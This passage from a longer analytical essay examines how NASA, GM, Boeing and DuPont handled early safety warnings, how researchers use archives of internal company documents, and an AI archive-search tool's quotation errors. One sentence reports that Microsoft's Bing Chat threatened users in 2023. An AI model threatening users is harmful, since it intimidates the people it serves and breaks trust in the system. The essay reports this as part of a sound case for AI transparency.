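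Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked several colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for the images. They knew of none, and NASA cancelled that morning's request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham had not asked the engineers who were analysing the strike, and later said publicly that she had not known they wanted images.

The engineers then learned that they would have to show a "mandatory need" for the images, which they could not do because they needed the images to find out how bad the damage was. The board said this reversed the usual burden of proof, since engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe instead of somebody having to prove that it was safe. NASA's managers wanted strong evidence before they would allow the imaging, whereas Pauker and Kassirer's doctors test when the evidence is too weak to justify treatment.

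Rocha wrote an email calling the decision "bordering on irresponsible" but did not send it because he did not want to jump the chain of command.

On 24 January, the engineers reported that their analysis did not show a danger to the flight, but they stressed how uncertain it was. Managers therefore did not overrule engineers who knew the shuttle was doomed. An hour later, a manager summarised the findings aloud at Ham's meeting, without the engineers' charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty", but Ham summed up the strike as a matter of repairs after landing, and the official minutes did not mention it. This is close to what March and Simon meant by uncertainty absorption. Three days later, Rocha and several colleagues told their own manager that they agreed with the conclusion, although most of the engineers still wanted the images.

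Ham also believed that nothing could be done about any damage. The board later described a rescue and repair scenario that might have saved the crew, so NASA may have had several days in which to act. But NASA never investigated this possibility during the flight. Leaders who assume that a problem has no solution have little reason to find out whether the problem exists.

### General Motors: more than ten years

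The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small GM cars could slip out of the "run" position while someone was driving, stalling the engine and cutting power to the airbags. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) describes a Cobalt that stalled on GM's test track in 2004 when the driver's knee brushed the key fob. GM ordered a recall in February 2014 that eventually covered 2.6 million cars. By GM's own count, the switch had caused more than 50 crashes and at least 13 deaths.

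GM hired Anton Valukas, a lawyer and former federal prosecutor, to find out why this had taken so long. One reason was that GM staff did not regard a stall as dangerous. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, quotes Valukas as saying they thought a driver could still control a stalled car and steer it to the side of the road. They therefore classified the first report on the Cobalt as a non-safety issue. Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence* explains that GM treated stalling as a "customer convenience" issue, so it got far less attention.

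GM could have kept this classification only while nobody connected the stalls with the airbags. It had a committee that should have been able to make this connection. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) explains that the committee's members worked on different vehicle systems so that they would recognise when a problem in one affected another. But GM staff failed to understand that a car that stalled on the road would have no working airbags.

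Many groups discussed the switch, but none took charge of it. Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect* quotes Valukas as writing that it had passed through "an astonishing number of committees" and that he could not establish who had made decisions. Some employees took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed that GM's lawyers did not want any. Committees can keep discussing a hazard without acting if each leaves it to somebody else, and without notes the next committee has to start again.

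The investigations that GM did carry out were often poor. According to Insurance Journal's *GM Report Uncovers 11 Years of Mishandling Ignition Switch* (2014), a product safety team tried to reproduce the problems drivers had reported by driving around a company parking lot. GM's lawyers also failed to heed warnings that a court might order the company to pay punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and are added to any compensation for the victim. This doesn't fit well with the theory that GM calculated that delay would be profitable, since its lawyers had been told that delay could be very expensive.

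GM engineers were also looking for a root cause, and they struggled to explain why later cars did not have the problem. A colleague had approved a new switch for cars built from the 2007 model year, but the engineers never compared it with the old one. GM issued its recall after an engineer working for the family of a woman who had died in a Cobalt eventually compared the two switches and found that the part had changed.

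### Can a company investigate itself?

GM's board and its chief executive, Mary Barra, had hired Valukas, who chaired the company's outside law firm, Jenner & Block. He found that Barra and other top executives knew few details of the problem. He also found no deliberate cover-up, according to The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released*. Both findings suited the company. Michigan Public (2014) reports that Barra had refused to answer detailed questions from Congress and the press until Valukas finished.

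GM responded to the report by forcing out 15 employees and setting up a compensation fund. In DBusiness' *GM Receives 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Report*, Barra says GM will act on all the report's recommendations.

In *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*, the Center for Auto Safety objected that GM could hardly have been unaware that stalling was dangerous. It said a federal judge had ruled against GM on this issue in 1976, in a case about a part that could make cars stall, and had fined the company the maximum amount for failing to recall them. Engineers in 2004 may not have known about a 28-year-old ruling, but GM's lawyers had less excuse for not knowing. The group also complained that Valukas had ignored 2,004 reports of deaths and injuries that GM had filed with regulators on the recalled models. Those reports do not show that the switch caused the harm, but they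 were an obvious place to look for further victims.

In 2015, GM agreed to pay $900 million to settle a federal criminal case in which prosecutors charged it with concealing the defect from its regulator. The case makes it harder to treat the finding of no cover-up as conclusive.

The most damaging passages in the Valukas report on GM are easier to believe, because neither GM nor its law firm had any reason to invent them. They also rest on extensive evidence, which the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws* puts at more than 350 interviews and 41 million documents. The claim that top executives did not know about the flaws is weaker, because it comes from a lawyer they had hired.

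### Boeing: nineteen weeks between crashes

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The pilots counteracted it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in similar circumstances on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people.

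The table follows *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft safety in the United States.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6–7 November 2018 | Boeing and then the FAA tell pilots how to respond to the fault, without mentioning MCAS |
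| 10 November | Boeing describes MCAS to airlines, many of which have asked for more information |
| 27 November | Boeing tells American Airlines pilots that it may fix the software in about six weeks |
| 3–11 December | FAA staff estimate how many more crashes to expect and present the estimate to a review board |
| 30 January 2019 | Boeing proposes that pilots need only written training material on MCAS |
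| 1 March | The FAA agrees to evaluate this proposal but warns Boeing that it may not be enough |
| 10 March | The second crash |
| 13 March | The FAA grounds the 737 MAX |

Boeing and the FAA had identified the role of MCAS within days of the first crash, and Boeing was already working on a fix. They let the aircraft keep flying in the meantime because they expected pilots to recognise the fault and switch off the system that moved the nose. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee that "pilots are part of the system".

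Boeing had evidence that pilots might not respond to the fault in time. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to it in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic". The FAA assumes in its guidance that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the test in at least six internal documents but could find no record of having told the FAA. Michael Teal, the aircraft's chief project engineer, said he learned of the result only when preparing for his interview with the committee in 2020.

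### An estimate of 15 more crashes

In December, the FAA estimated that without a software fix, the fleet could have more than 15 further fatal crashes over its 30-year life, killing more than 2,900 people. The committee describes this as one crash every two years. At that rate, the chance of a crash in the seven months before July 2019, when the FAA expected the fix, would be about 25%.

But the estimate was for an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft, and only a few hundred were flying. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years is one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. If about 400 aircraft were in service on average until July, the chance of a crash before the fix was about 2%, and the expected number of deaths was about five.

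The lower figure makes the decision to wait easier to understand, but it depends on the FAA's assumption that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly. If ten in 100 failed instead of one, the chance of another crash before July would be more than 20%. The committee thought the FAA had greatly overestimated how well pilots would respond, given that Boeing's own test pilot had responded slowly. One slow response cannot establish a failure rate, but it was a good reason to test more pilots before relying on the figure. Boeing apparently did not share the result, so the FAA may never have had the chance to consider it.

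Boeing also delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes, bringing the fleet to 387, so the risk grew while everyone waited for the fix.

Stephen Dickson, who later became head of the FAA, told the committee that the agency had not really known the root cause of the first crash at the time. In later written answers, he acknowledged that the FAA had known that a faulty sensor triggered MCAS and had already decided to require a design change. The FAA said it left MCAS out of its instructions to pilots because an unfamiliar name might confuse them in an emergency.

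After the second crash, the FAA still wanted proof of danger. On 12 March, it said that its review of the data provided "no basis to order grounding the aircraft", although authorities in China, Britain, Australia and several other countries had already grounded it. The next morning, Boeing showed Bahrami that the two flights had followed similar paths. It also showed him a part from the wreckage which indicated that MCAS could have been active. The FAA grounded the aircraft that afternoon.

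### The letters to Boeing's board

Ed Pierson, a former senior manager at the factory that assembled the 737 MAX, warned Boeing in the summer of 2018 that exhausted staff and schedule pressure were putting quality at risk, and he recommended halting production. After the first crash, he wrote to the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December and to every board member on 19 February 2019. The board never replied, and the second crash came less than three weeks after he wrote to it.

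The committee found no evidence that the factory problems Pierson described contributed to either crash. The board should have investigated his concerns, but doing so might not have led it to MCAS. Muilenburg testified that Boeing had looked into Pierson's concerns, added quality checks and given him information in return. Pierson denies receiving any. Muilenburg also said that competitive pressure "never" took priority over safety, while the committee concluded that Boeing had put its schedule first.

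### Who knew, and what they expected others to do

| | Columbia | General Motors | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Film of foam hitting the wing | Stalls on the test track and the road | The first crash, and what it revealed about MCAS |
| Who received it | Engineers and mission managers | Engineers, lawyers and several committees | Boeing and the FAA |
| How they classified it | A repair to make after landing | Customer convenience | A fault that pilots could handle |
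| Who decided | Mission managers | Nobody whom Valukas could identify | The FAA and Boeing |
| What ended the delay | Loss of the shuttle | An outside engineer's discovery, then a recall | A second crash, then grounding |
| What top leaders knew | Mission leaders knew of the strike but said they did not know engineers wanted images | Few details, according to Valukas | Boeing's leaders knew of the crash and had letters about its factory |

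GM and Boeing both relied on users to prevent the harm. GM staff expected drivers to steer a stalled car off the road, and Boeing expected pilots to overcome MCAS. Managers in the recall experiment similarly relied on physicians. This is reasonable if users know about the fault and have time to respond. But Cobalt drivers did not know they had lost their airbags, and most 737 MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS before the first crash.

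The three cases differ most in how widely information was shared. GM comes closest to Turner's theory, in which different groups each know part of the problem. By contrast, NASA's photo analysts emailed the film of the foam strike to hundreds of people the day after launch. The problem at NASA was how managers interpreted the information and what they would accept as proof.

Boeing and the FAA agreed that the danger was serious enough that the software had to change. The dispute was over how much risk to accept until then. As the deterrence account predicts, there was a private estimate of the harm, but it was the FAA's, not Boeing's. The committee could not establish which senior FAA officials had seen it, and Bahrami said he was not familiar with its details.

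These differences affect the remedy. If Valukas was right that GM's executives did not know of the defect, better internal reporting might have brought the recall forward by years. It would have helped less at NASA, where the mission's leaders already knew of the foam strike. NASA needed a rule that let engineers order images of the shuttle without first proving that it was in danger.

### What inquiries can find out, and what they miss

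Official investigators usually see far more evidence than academics do. According to a speech published by the Department of Energy (2003), the Columbia board had a staff of about 120, who reviewed 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 interviews. The House committee received about 600,000 pages of records on the 737 MAX. Congress can also compel testimony, which researchers and private lawyers such as Valukas cannot do.

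Investigators who have records as well as testimony can check one against the other. Bahrami told the House committee that he did not recall discussing the 737 MAX with Boeing between the crashes. Boeing's emails show that one of its vice presidents arranged a call with him about Lion Air for 25 January 2019, although the committee could not confirm that the call took place. But even a powerful inquiry may not get everything. The FAA refused to give the committee its internal communications about the crash estimate.

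Investigators also choose which causes to look for. The Columbia board decided that management practices were "as much a cause" of the accident as the foam. According to Spaceflight Now, the board thought from early on that the accident was unlikely to be random, and talks with members of Congress encouraged it to examine the whole programme. The board might have blamed only the foam if its inquiry had been narrower.

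A larger problem is that these investigators started from disasters and knew how each had ended. The Columbia board wrote that "in retrospect" the foam that hit Atlantis in October 2002 was a strong signal. But by then debris had damaged the shuttle on more than 100 flights, and hindsight bias makes it easy to pick out the one incident that mattered. The board did not count how often managers had correctly turned down similar requests from engineers. Harold Gehman, the board's chairman, says in *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* that a report on all the good things NASA does would have been thicker.

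The board compared Columbia's flight with a 1988 flight of Atlantis, which was also hit by debris during launch. Mission Control asked the Atlantis crew the next day to inspect the damage with a camera on the shuttle's robotic arm, which shows that NASA could treat a debris strike as urgent. Columbia was not carrying an arm, and its crew would have needed a spacewalk to see the damaged area, so inspecting the damage was a bigger decision. Engineers had also seen the Atlantis crew's pictures but were still surprised by how badly damaged the shuttle was when it landed. Images of Columbia would have been much better than guessing, but somebody would still have had to interpret them correctly.

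## Archives of internal company documents and how far to trust them

Public archives of internal company papers let anyone look beyond the documents that investigators chose to quote in an official inquiry. Most of these papers became public through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Others came from leaks, freedom of information requests and campaigners' own collections.

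### The main archives

Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher, recalls in *UCSF Makes Internal Firearm Industry Documents Public* that the largest archive began in 1994 with about 10,000 pages from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. Lawsuits by US states then forced cigarette companies to release millions of documents. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) set up the Industry Documents Library in 2002 to house them and has since added papers from the drug, opioid, chemical, food, fossil fuel and firearm industries.

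The table's figure for the UCSF library comes from *INDRA* (Akselrad and Proctor, 2026), and its figures for the opioid archive come from *Purdue’s development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition* (DiMario, Knight and colleagues, 2026).

| Archive | Holder | Size | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCSF Industry Documents Library | UCSF | About 150 million pages (2026) | Free online |
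| Opioid Industry Documents Archive (part of the UCSF library) | UCSF and Johns Hopkins University | 6.6 million documents, or 31 million pages (February 2026) | Free online |
| ToxicDocs, on toxic substances | Columbia University and the City University of New York | Millions of pages | Free online |

According to the Opioid Industry Documents Archive's *Frequently Asked Questions*, users with an account can download 200 documents at a time, and programmers can search the full text automatically. The archive does not own the copyright, so users must work out whether they need permission to reproduce a document.

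The collections are growing quickly. UCSF expects to publish about 7 million documents from the e-cigarette maker Juul, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *New Endo Documents Added; Juul Labs Collection reaches 4 million documents* (2025). WTOP News' *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma's settlement, by the numbers* (2026) reports that Purdue, which made the opioid painkiller OxyContin, must release 30 million documents under a settlement that took effect in May 2026. That is more than four times what the whole opioid archive held in February.

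Other industries have left a much thinner record. UCSF's fossil fuel archive opened with just over 1,000 documents, which the Climate Investigations Center had collected over two decades, according to DeSmog's *UCSF Adds Fossil Fuels To Industry Documents Library* (2019). Scholars still have only tens of thousands of pages of internal fossil fuel documents. UCSF's first set of talc documents contained 3,500 items from investigations and lawsuits alleging that Johnson & Johnson knew its talc contained asbestos, which the company denies.

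Technology companies' internal documents have mostly become public through leaks. FBarchive, at the Harvard Kennedy School, holds Facebook documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked in 2021. A leaker usually takes documents that seem important, whereas legal discovery can also bring out routine ones.

### How researchers read the documents

DiMario and colleagues wanted to know why Purdue developed a version of OxyContin that was harder to abuse. Their first search terms, such as "abuse-deterrent" and "tamper-resistant", each returned about 8,000 to 55,000 results. They read the top 20 for each term to learn the vocabulary, then searched for "abuse-deterrent" in Purdue papers from before 2010, which left 80 documents. They read these in date order and labelled the themes, events and people in each one. They then searched for the companies, drugs and lawsuits named in these documents,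 a method called snowball sampling. Finally, they checked their account against court records and regulators' documents.

Researchers found that Purdue first proposed an abuse-deterrent version of its pills to protect its patents from a cheaper generic drug. The company slowed the work in 2006, after winning a patent case, and resumed it when a change in regulation seemed likely to keep competitors out. This timing is good evidence of a commercial motive, because winning a patent case didn't make the old pills safer. But a search for "abuse-deterrent" can miss emails in which staff discussed overdoses in other words. Snowball sampling reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

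Coding the documents also depends on judgment. In *Efforts to Secure Nicotine and Cannabis Product Placements in Popular Media*, a study of Juul's papers, one researcher reviewed the documents and three experienced colleagues checked the coding. The whole team discussed any disagreements until they reached consensus. People who have seen a colleague's label may accept it, so having two people code the same documents separately is a stronger check.

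To show that a company knew something, a researcher has to establish when somebody wrote a memo and who received it. Distribution lists, replies and later memos that mention it all help. So do Bates numbers, the serial numbers that lawyers stamp on documents, because they let a researcher find the papers filed next to a memo, although a document's number may change from one case to another. Software generated most of the opioid archive's catalogue, and the catalogue contains errors. Some of Juul's compressed folders reached UCSF as separate files, which its archivists found had little value without the original folder.

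The number of search results is a poor measure of how much a company discussed a subject. When Akselrad and Proctor searched for the "College of Tobacco Knowledge", an industry training course, they found 2,936 documents, but nearly two-thirds were duplicates.

Researchers compare a company's internal documents with what it told the public at the time, as they have done with DuPont's papers on the chemical PFOA.

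### Tobacco: private knowledge and public doubt

In 1952, *Reader's Digest* ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton" about studies that linked smoking to lung cancer. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) reports that cigarette companies privately acknowledged the studies' conclusions but feared their share prices would fall if the public accepted them.

In 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, reaching an estimated 43 million readers. The company presidents who signed it called people's health "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and promised to cooperate with public health officials.

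The tobacco companies also founded a committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, to fund independent scientists. By 1986 it claimed to have spent more than $130 million. But lawyers usually chose the projects, and they rejected proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous or nicotine addictive. Most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. In a 1990 trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools that had received grants.

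A 1969 Brown & Williamson memo contains the best-known line in the archives, "Doubt is our product". On its own, the memo is evidence of a strategy, but it does not establish what its author believed about cancer. It is damning because other papers show that companies had accepted the evidence they were disputing. Similarly, the signatures on the Frank Statement matter because they show which company presidents publicly reassured smokers. A president may never have read his chemists' reports, but if he had read the evidence before signing, the reassurance was dishonest.

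Tobacco is therefore a strong example of the deterrence account, in which leaders understand a warning but put off acting because delay is profitable. It is a poor guide to how leaders respond to ambiguous threats, since the companies were not waiting to find out whether the danger was real.

### Searching with INDRA

Nobody could read all 150 million pages in the UCSF library. In September 2026, Akselrad and Proctor introduced INDRA, a free tool that uses Anthropic's language model Claude to search the UCSF library, ToxicDocs and several other archives.

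A researcher chooses which documents INDRA will analyse, up to about five scholarly books' worth at a time. INDRA's language model must cite a document for each factual claim, and INDRA marks statements that rely on the model's training or interpretation. Before the answer appears, a separate program that uses no language model checks every quotation against the scanned text, allowing for small scanning errors, and removes any it cannot find.

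Akselrad and Proctor gave INDRA and an ordinary version of Claude, Sonnet 5, the same documents and compared their quotations.

| Type of error | INDRA | Sonnet 5 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Invented quotations | 0 of 3,643 | A handful |
| Real quotations credited to the wrong document, with a light load of documents | 0.5% | 5.1% |
| Real quotations credited to the wrong document, with a heavy load | 0.6% | 9.2% |

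If errors are independent, finding no invented quotations among 3,643 means the true rate is probably below about 1 in 1,200. INDRA's misattributions are rare, but a sample of that size would contain about 20 at these rates. A misattribution could place a company's knowledge in the wrong department or decade, so researchers still need to open the original before relying on a quotation. When Sonnet 5 had no documents, 65% of its answers contained quotations that nobody could verify.

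INDRA's checks cannot detect whether a document is honest. When cigarette makers wrote privately that "smoking is an adult custom only", INDRA sometimes treated the statement as sincere. Akselrad and Proctor call this the gullibility problem. Proctor testifies as an expert witness against cigarette companies, and decades of evidence justify suspicion of the companies' memos. But a tool that treated every reassuring memo as a lie would wrongly dismiss memos from an honest company.

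The wording of early questions also influences later answers, so a researcher who asks how a company hid a risk should start a new session and ask what the company did to reduce it.

### What the archives leave out

Plaintiffs' lawyers request documents that may help them win, so an archive may contain every complaint about a product but few of the tests that reassured managers. Trial exhibits are even more selective. The opioid archive partly avoids this problem because, for several prominent cases, it includes everything the companies gave the plaintiffs, not only what lawyers cited in court.

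Companies can withhold confidential legal advice, and some documents no longer exist. Akselrad and Proctor suggest searching for phrases such as "please destroy" to learn what kinds of papers companies wanted destroyed. Employees may also write with a future lawsuit in mind. After US courts widened discovery in 1970, cigarette makers told staff to use guarded language, and industry lawyers held seminars on "caution in writing". A lack of alarming memos in later years is therefore weak evidence that people had stopped worrying.

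A document written by one person also doesn't establish what the company knew. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani, Singer and colleagues describe a 1980 booklet in which the American Petroleum Institute played down climate risks. Six months earlier, the engineer John Laurmann had warned the institute's climate task force that global warming could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Minutes or replies would help show whether the task force's members believed him and whether they told the people who wrote the booklet.

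In a large enough archive, a few documents will look terrible whatever the company did. If one in 100,000 documents at a careful company looked damning out of context, an archive of 7 million would contain about 70. A reckless company with an archive of the same size might have 700, but a reader who saw only the ten worst from each could not tell the two companies apart.

A company that acts promptly is less likely to face the lawsuits that would make its files public, so the archives overrepresent companies that acted late or not at all. They can provide excellent evidence of what one company knew and did, but not of how often companies act on similar warnings.

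### When selective quotation is a good defence

Companies usually respond to damaging documents by accusing their critics of quoting selectively. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, made this accusation about coverage of Haugen's leak.

Companies sometimes rightly object that their internal documents are quoted out of context. In March 2015, the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic. The next day, its manufacturer, Monsanto, produced a memo containing the words "a probable human carcinogen". Monsanto was reporting the agency's classification in order to dispute it, but the words look like a confession when quoted alone.

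The defence also holds if later tests overturned an early finding, or if managers considered a warning and had good reasons to reject it. It is weaker if several authors reached the same conclusion over many years, or if the company has the complete file but won't release the context it says is missing.

The weedkiller paraquat is a harder case. Its manufacturer, ICI, considered adding an emetic, a drug that causes vomiting, to save people who swallowed it. In 1970 an ICI chemist wrote that no emetic would work quickly enough after a lethal dose. The next year, an ICI scientist judged one compound "not suitable" for the same reason. ICI chose that same compound in 1976, after a working party had evaluated four candidates. Akselrad and Proctor conclude that ICI and its successor, Syngenta, sold the emetic as a safety feature despite knowing it would not save lives.

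Both letters are taken from an expert's report in a lawsuit against Syngenta, so selective quotation is a reasonable concern. Syngenta has published its own account of how medical opinion on emetics evolved. The best test would be to read the working party's papers. The earlier letters would be much less damaging if new experiments between 1971 and 1976 had changed its members' minds, but fair to quote if the working party had no new evidence that the drug acted in time.

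### Internal research at technology companies

Cigarette makers had to commission research to learn how their product affected people. Social media companies collect data about their users every day, so they may notice harm sooner, as Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*. But the companies' researchers generally sign non-disclosure agreements and need permission to publish.

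Haugen's leak included Facebook's research on how Instagram harmed teenagers' mental health. Later, four people who had worked at Meta, Facebook's parent company, gave Congress documents and alleged that it had hidden research on risks to children who used its apps and virtual reality headsets. They said that Meta had deleted or edited evidence and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data. Meta replied that any such deletions would have been made to protect minors' privacy. Comparing the original files with the edited ones could help settle this, because protecting privacy would justify removing a child's name but not the research finding.

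If lawyers did advise staff not to collect data, the effect could be worse than deleting it, because there would be no findings to uncover in discovery.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues conclude that technology companies routinely detect harm and choose not to disclose it. Leaks can show that this has happened, but not that it is routine, because employees have little reason to leak research that their company published or acted on.

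The research that companies publish can also give a misleading picture. In one study, Meta counted benefits to well-being as statistically significant at the lenient 10% level. In another, conducted with outside academics, leaving the platform before the 2020 US election appeared to reduce votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. The probability of so large a difference by chance was 1.5%, but the researchers corrected for having tested many outcomes, which raised the figure to 7.6%, and reported no significant effect. The effect would have been significant at the 10% level used in the well-being study. The correction was good practice, so this comparison does not prove bias, but it shows why a company should apply the same standard to benefits and harms.

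### Tobacco and the case for AI transparency

Bommasani and colleagues use the tobacco record to argue that AI companies should disclose more about the risks of their models. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, requested their report in September 2024, the month he vetoed a bill to regulate advanced AI.

Bommasani and colleagues start with cigarette makers, which had private research on the harms of smoking and no duty to publish it. The companies could therefore dispute independent studies and lobby for a weak warning label, which the United States introduced in 1966. Lawsuits brought out the private research after decades of illness. The 1998 settlement was expected to cost the companies $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years. AI developers likewise know more than anyone else about their models, so the researchers recommend public disclosure, independent checks and protection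 for whistleblowers. They say they are not suggesting AI companies have the same motives as tobacco companies.

Epidemiologists could study smokers without a cigarette maker's permission, but outside researchers often cannot examine an unreleased AI model, or records of how people use a released one, unless the developer cooperates. The case for compulsory disclosure may therefore be stronger for AI than it was for tobacco, and it does not depend on assuming that developers are lying.

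The comparison between tobacco and AI companies is weaker on the evidence of harm. By the mid-1950s, there was robust evidence that smoking caused lung cancer. Some harms from AI, such as scams, are equally clear, but experts disagree about the most severe risks. An AI developer's files might contain inconsistent test results and honest disagreement rather than a clear answer that the company had hidden. Publishing them would let outsiders take part in the debate but might not settle it.

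The tobacco case also gives little support for relying on disclosure alone. Independent studies were already public when the Frank Statement appeared, and the companies still sustained doubt for decades. Bommasani and colleagues accept this, which is why they also want independent verification.

Unlike the cigarette makers of 1954, AI developers publish some unwelcome findings about their own products, but they choose which ones. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), Microsoft fixed the problem after its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023 but never published a report on what had gone wrong.

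Casper and colleagues also see a parallel with tobacco in calls to wait for more evidence before regulating AI. They place a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco beside a 2024 letter about AI from members of Congress, and the wording is strikingly similar. But similar wording is weak evidence of motive, because honest sceptics also ask for more evidence. Abdalla and Abdalla are more careful when they compare the tobacco and technology industries. They point out that litigation exposed the tobacco companies' intentions, and that without such evidence they cannot prove that technology companies set out to influence academic research.

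## DuPont's 1984 decision on PFOA, reconstructed from its documents

DuPont's papers on PFOA, a chemical it used to make the non-stick coating Teflon, contain both the warnings the company had and its own estimate of what acting on them would cost. Outsiders rarely get to see both. Shapira and Zingales, in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (2026), used these papers to ask whether DuPont could expect to gain by continuing to pollute, as the deterrence account would predict.

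### What DuPont knew by May 1984

DuPont began using PFOA in 1951 at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. By the early 1960s, its chief toxicologist had found that the chemical enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. In 1978 a company doctor noted raised liver enzymes in workers' blood. By the end of the decade, DuPont also knew that PFOA does not break down in the environment and builds up in the human body.

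In 1981 DuPont's supplier, 3M, told the company about a study that found eye defects in the fetuses of exposed rats. DuPont moved female workers away from PFOA and monitored seven babies whose mothers had worked with it. Two of the babies had defects of the eyes and nostrils. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later counted two affected babies out of five, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Says DuPont Withheld Chemical's Danger*.

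In 1984 DuPont employees quietly collected tap water from homes and public fountains near the plant. On 21 May, the company learned that the water systems of two nearby communities contained PFOA. Managers met at headquarters the next day to discuss the chemical, which they called C-8.

The managers at the meeting received a milder account. Schmid's *C-8 Meeting Summary* (1984) reported a consensus that C-8 "does not pose a health hazard at low level chronic exposure". The charts for the meeting described it as moderately toxic, with a half-life of two years in human blood, but ruled out cancer and birth defects. They mentioned the rat study and the transfer of female workers but not the two babies, and cited studies completed in 1982 that had found no adverse health effects. Seven months earlier, Raines (1983) had also told colleagues in *C-8 Environmental Status* that exposure had caused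 no known medical problems.

This looks like uncertainty absorption, since the managers got conclusions without the most worrying evidence. They also had little reason to feel reassured about the tap water, because DuPont had set no exposure limit for the public and Schmid did not expect measurements of the water's PFOA level for another two weeks.

### The options and the choice

Shapira and Zingales identify three options for DuPont: stop using PFOA, keep using it and pay to reduce the pollution, or keep using it without reducing the pollution. The cheapest equipment in the charts was a burner to destroy PFOA in the exhaust from the plant's dryers. It would cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, or about 15 cents per pound of product.

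Schmid expected the legal and medical departments to favour "total elimination" and the product group to reply that the business could not afford it. None of the options looked economically attractive to the business that made the product, although the costs seemed small for DuPont as a whole. The managers agreed that the decision would depend on corporate image and liability. They considered only the additional liability from then on, because DuPont was already liable for 32 years of operation.

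Schmid predicted that DuPont would eventually eliminate all PFOA emissions from its plants in a way that did not penalise the business. Instead, releases rose from 37,000 pounds in 1984 to 86,806 pounds in 1999, according to EWG (2003), an environmental campaign group. DuPont did not stop using PFOA until 2013.

The memo does not establish that the business side overruled the legal and medical departments, although Shapira and Zingales wrote in a 2017 summary of their research that this happened. In it, Schmid predicted what the departments would say but recorded no final choice. "Total elimination" could also have meant ending emissions of PFOA rather than its use. Shapira and Zingales take much of their account of the meeting from a book by Robert Bilott, the lawyer who sued DuPont, so the best evidence of the choice is what the company did afterwards.

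### How polluting could pay

To compare costs from different years, Shapira and Zingales discount them to their 1984 value. They put the burner's cost at $18.8 million, which is roughly $1 million to build it plus $1 million a year forever, discounted at 5.6% after inflation (1 + 1/0.056 = 18.9).

The other side of the comparison is what DuPont eventually paid. Shapira and Zingales say a $1 billion sanction in 2017 was worth about $100 million in 1984, which implies a discount rate of about 7%. Their detailed calculation uses 9.8%, the rate on short-term US government debt in 1984. At that rate, $1 billion paid in 2017 would be worth only $46 million in 1984. The total still comes to about $100 million because DuPont paid some of the money before 2017.

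| Year | Payment | Amount | Value in 1984 at 9.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | State fine | $0.2 million | Under $0.1 million |
| 2005 | Class action over drinking water, including a health study and medical monitoring | $457 million | $64 million |
| 2005 | Settlement with the EPA | $16.5 million | $2 million |
| 2017 | Settlement of about 3,500 personal lawsuits | $670 million | $31 million |
| Total | | $1,144 million | $97 million |

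The table leaves out an undisclosed settlement in 2001 with the Tennants, a farming family whose cattle had died.

Suppose DuPont's managers foresaw these payments exactly but did not know whether anyone would catch the company. If p is the chance of being caught, the expected sanction is p × $100 million. Buying the burner is cheaper than polluting only if this exceeds $18.8 million, so p must be above about 19%.

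Stopping altogether would have been much harder to justify to shareholders. Shapira and Zingales estimate that PFOA was worth $1.1 billion in profits in 1984 dollars, 11 times the sanctions. On these figures, DuPont would have kept using PFOA even if it had been certain to be caught.

The 19% figure also assumes that the burner would have saved DuPont the entire sanction. That assumption is generous, because the burner would have treated only exhaust from the dryers. According to the charts, yearly releases were 16,000 pounds to water, 16,000 to air and 5,000 in products. DuPont planned to reduce its river discharges separately, by using a different chemical in one of its processes. If the burner had avoided only half of the sanction, the break-even chance would have been 38%.

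| Assumption | Chance of being caught below which polluting pays |
|---|---|
| Shapira and Zingales' main estimate | 19% |
| Every payment comes ten years sooner | 7.4% |
| Discounting uses the ten-year government rate on the day of the meeting, 13.5% | 27% |
| The burner avoids only half of the sanctions | 38% |

The ten-year rate is arguably the better choice for payments that were decades away. It makes polluting look more profitable still.

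### The cost to everyone else

Shapira and Zingales estimate that the pollution did at least $369 million of harm to society in 1984 dollars, nearly 20 times the cost of the burner.

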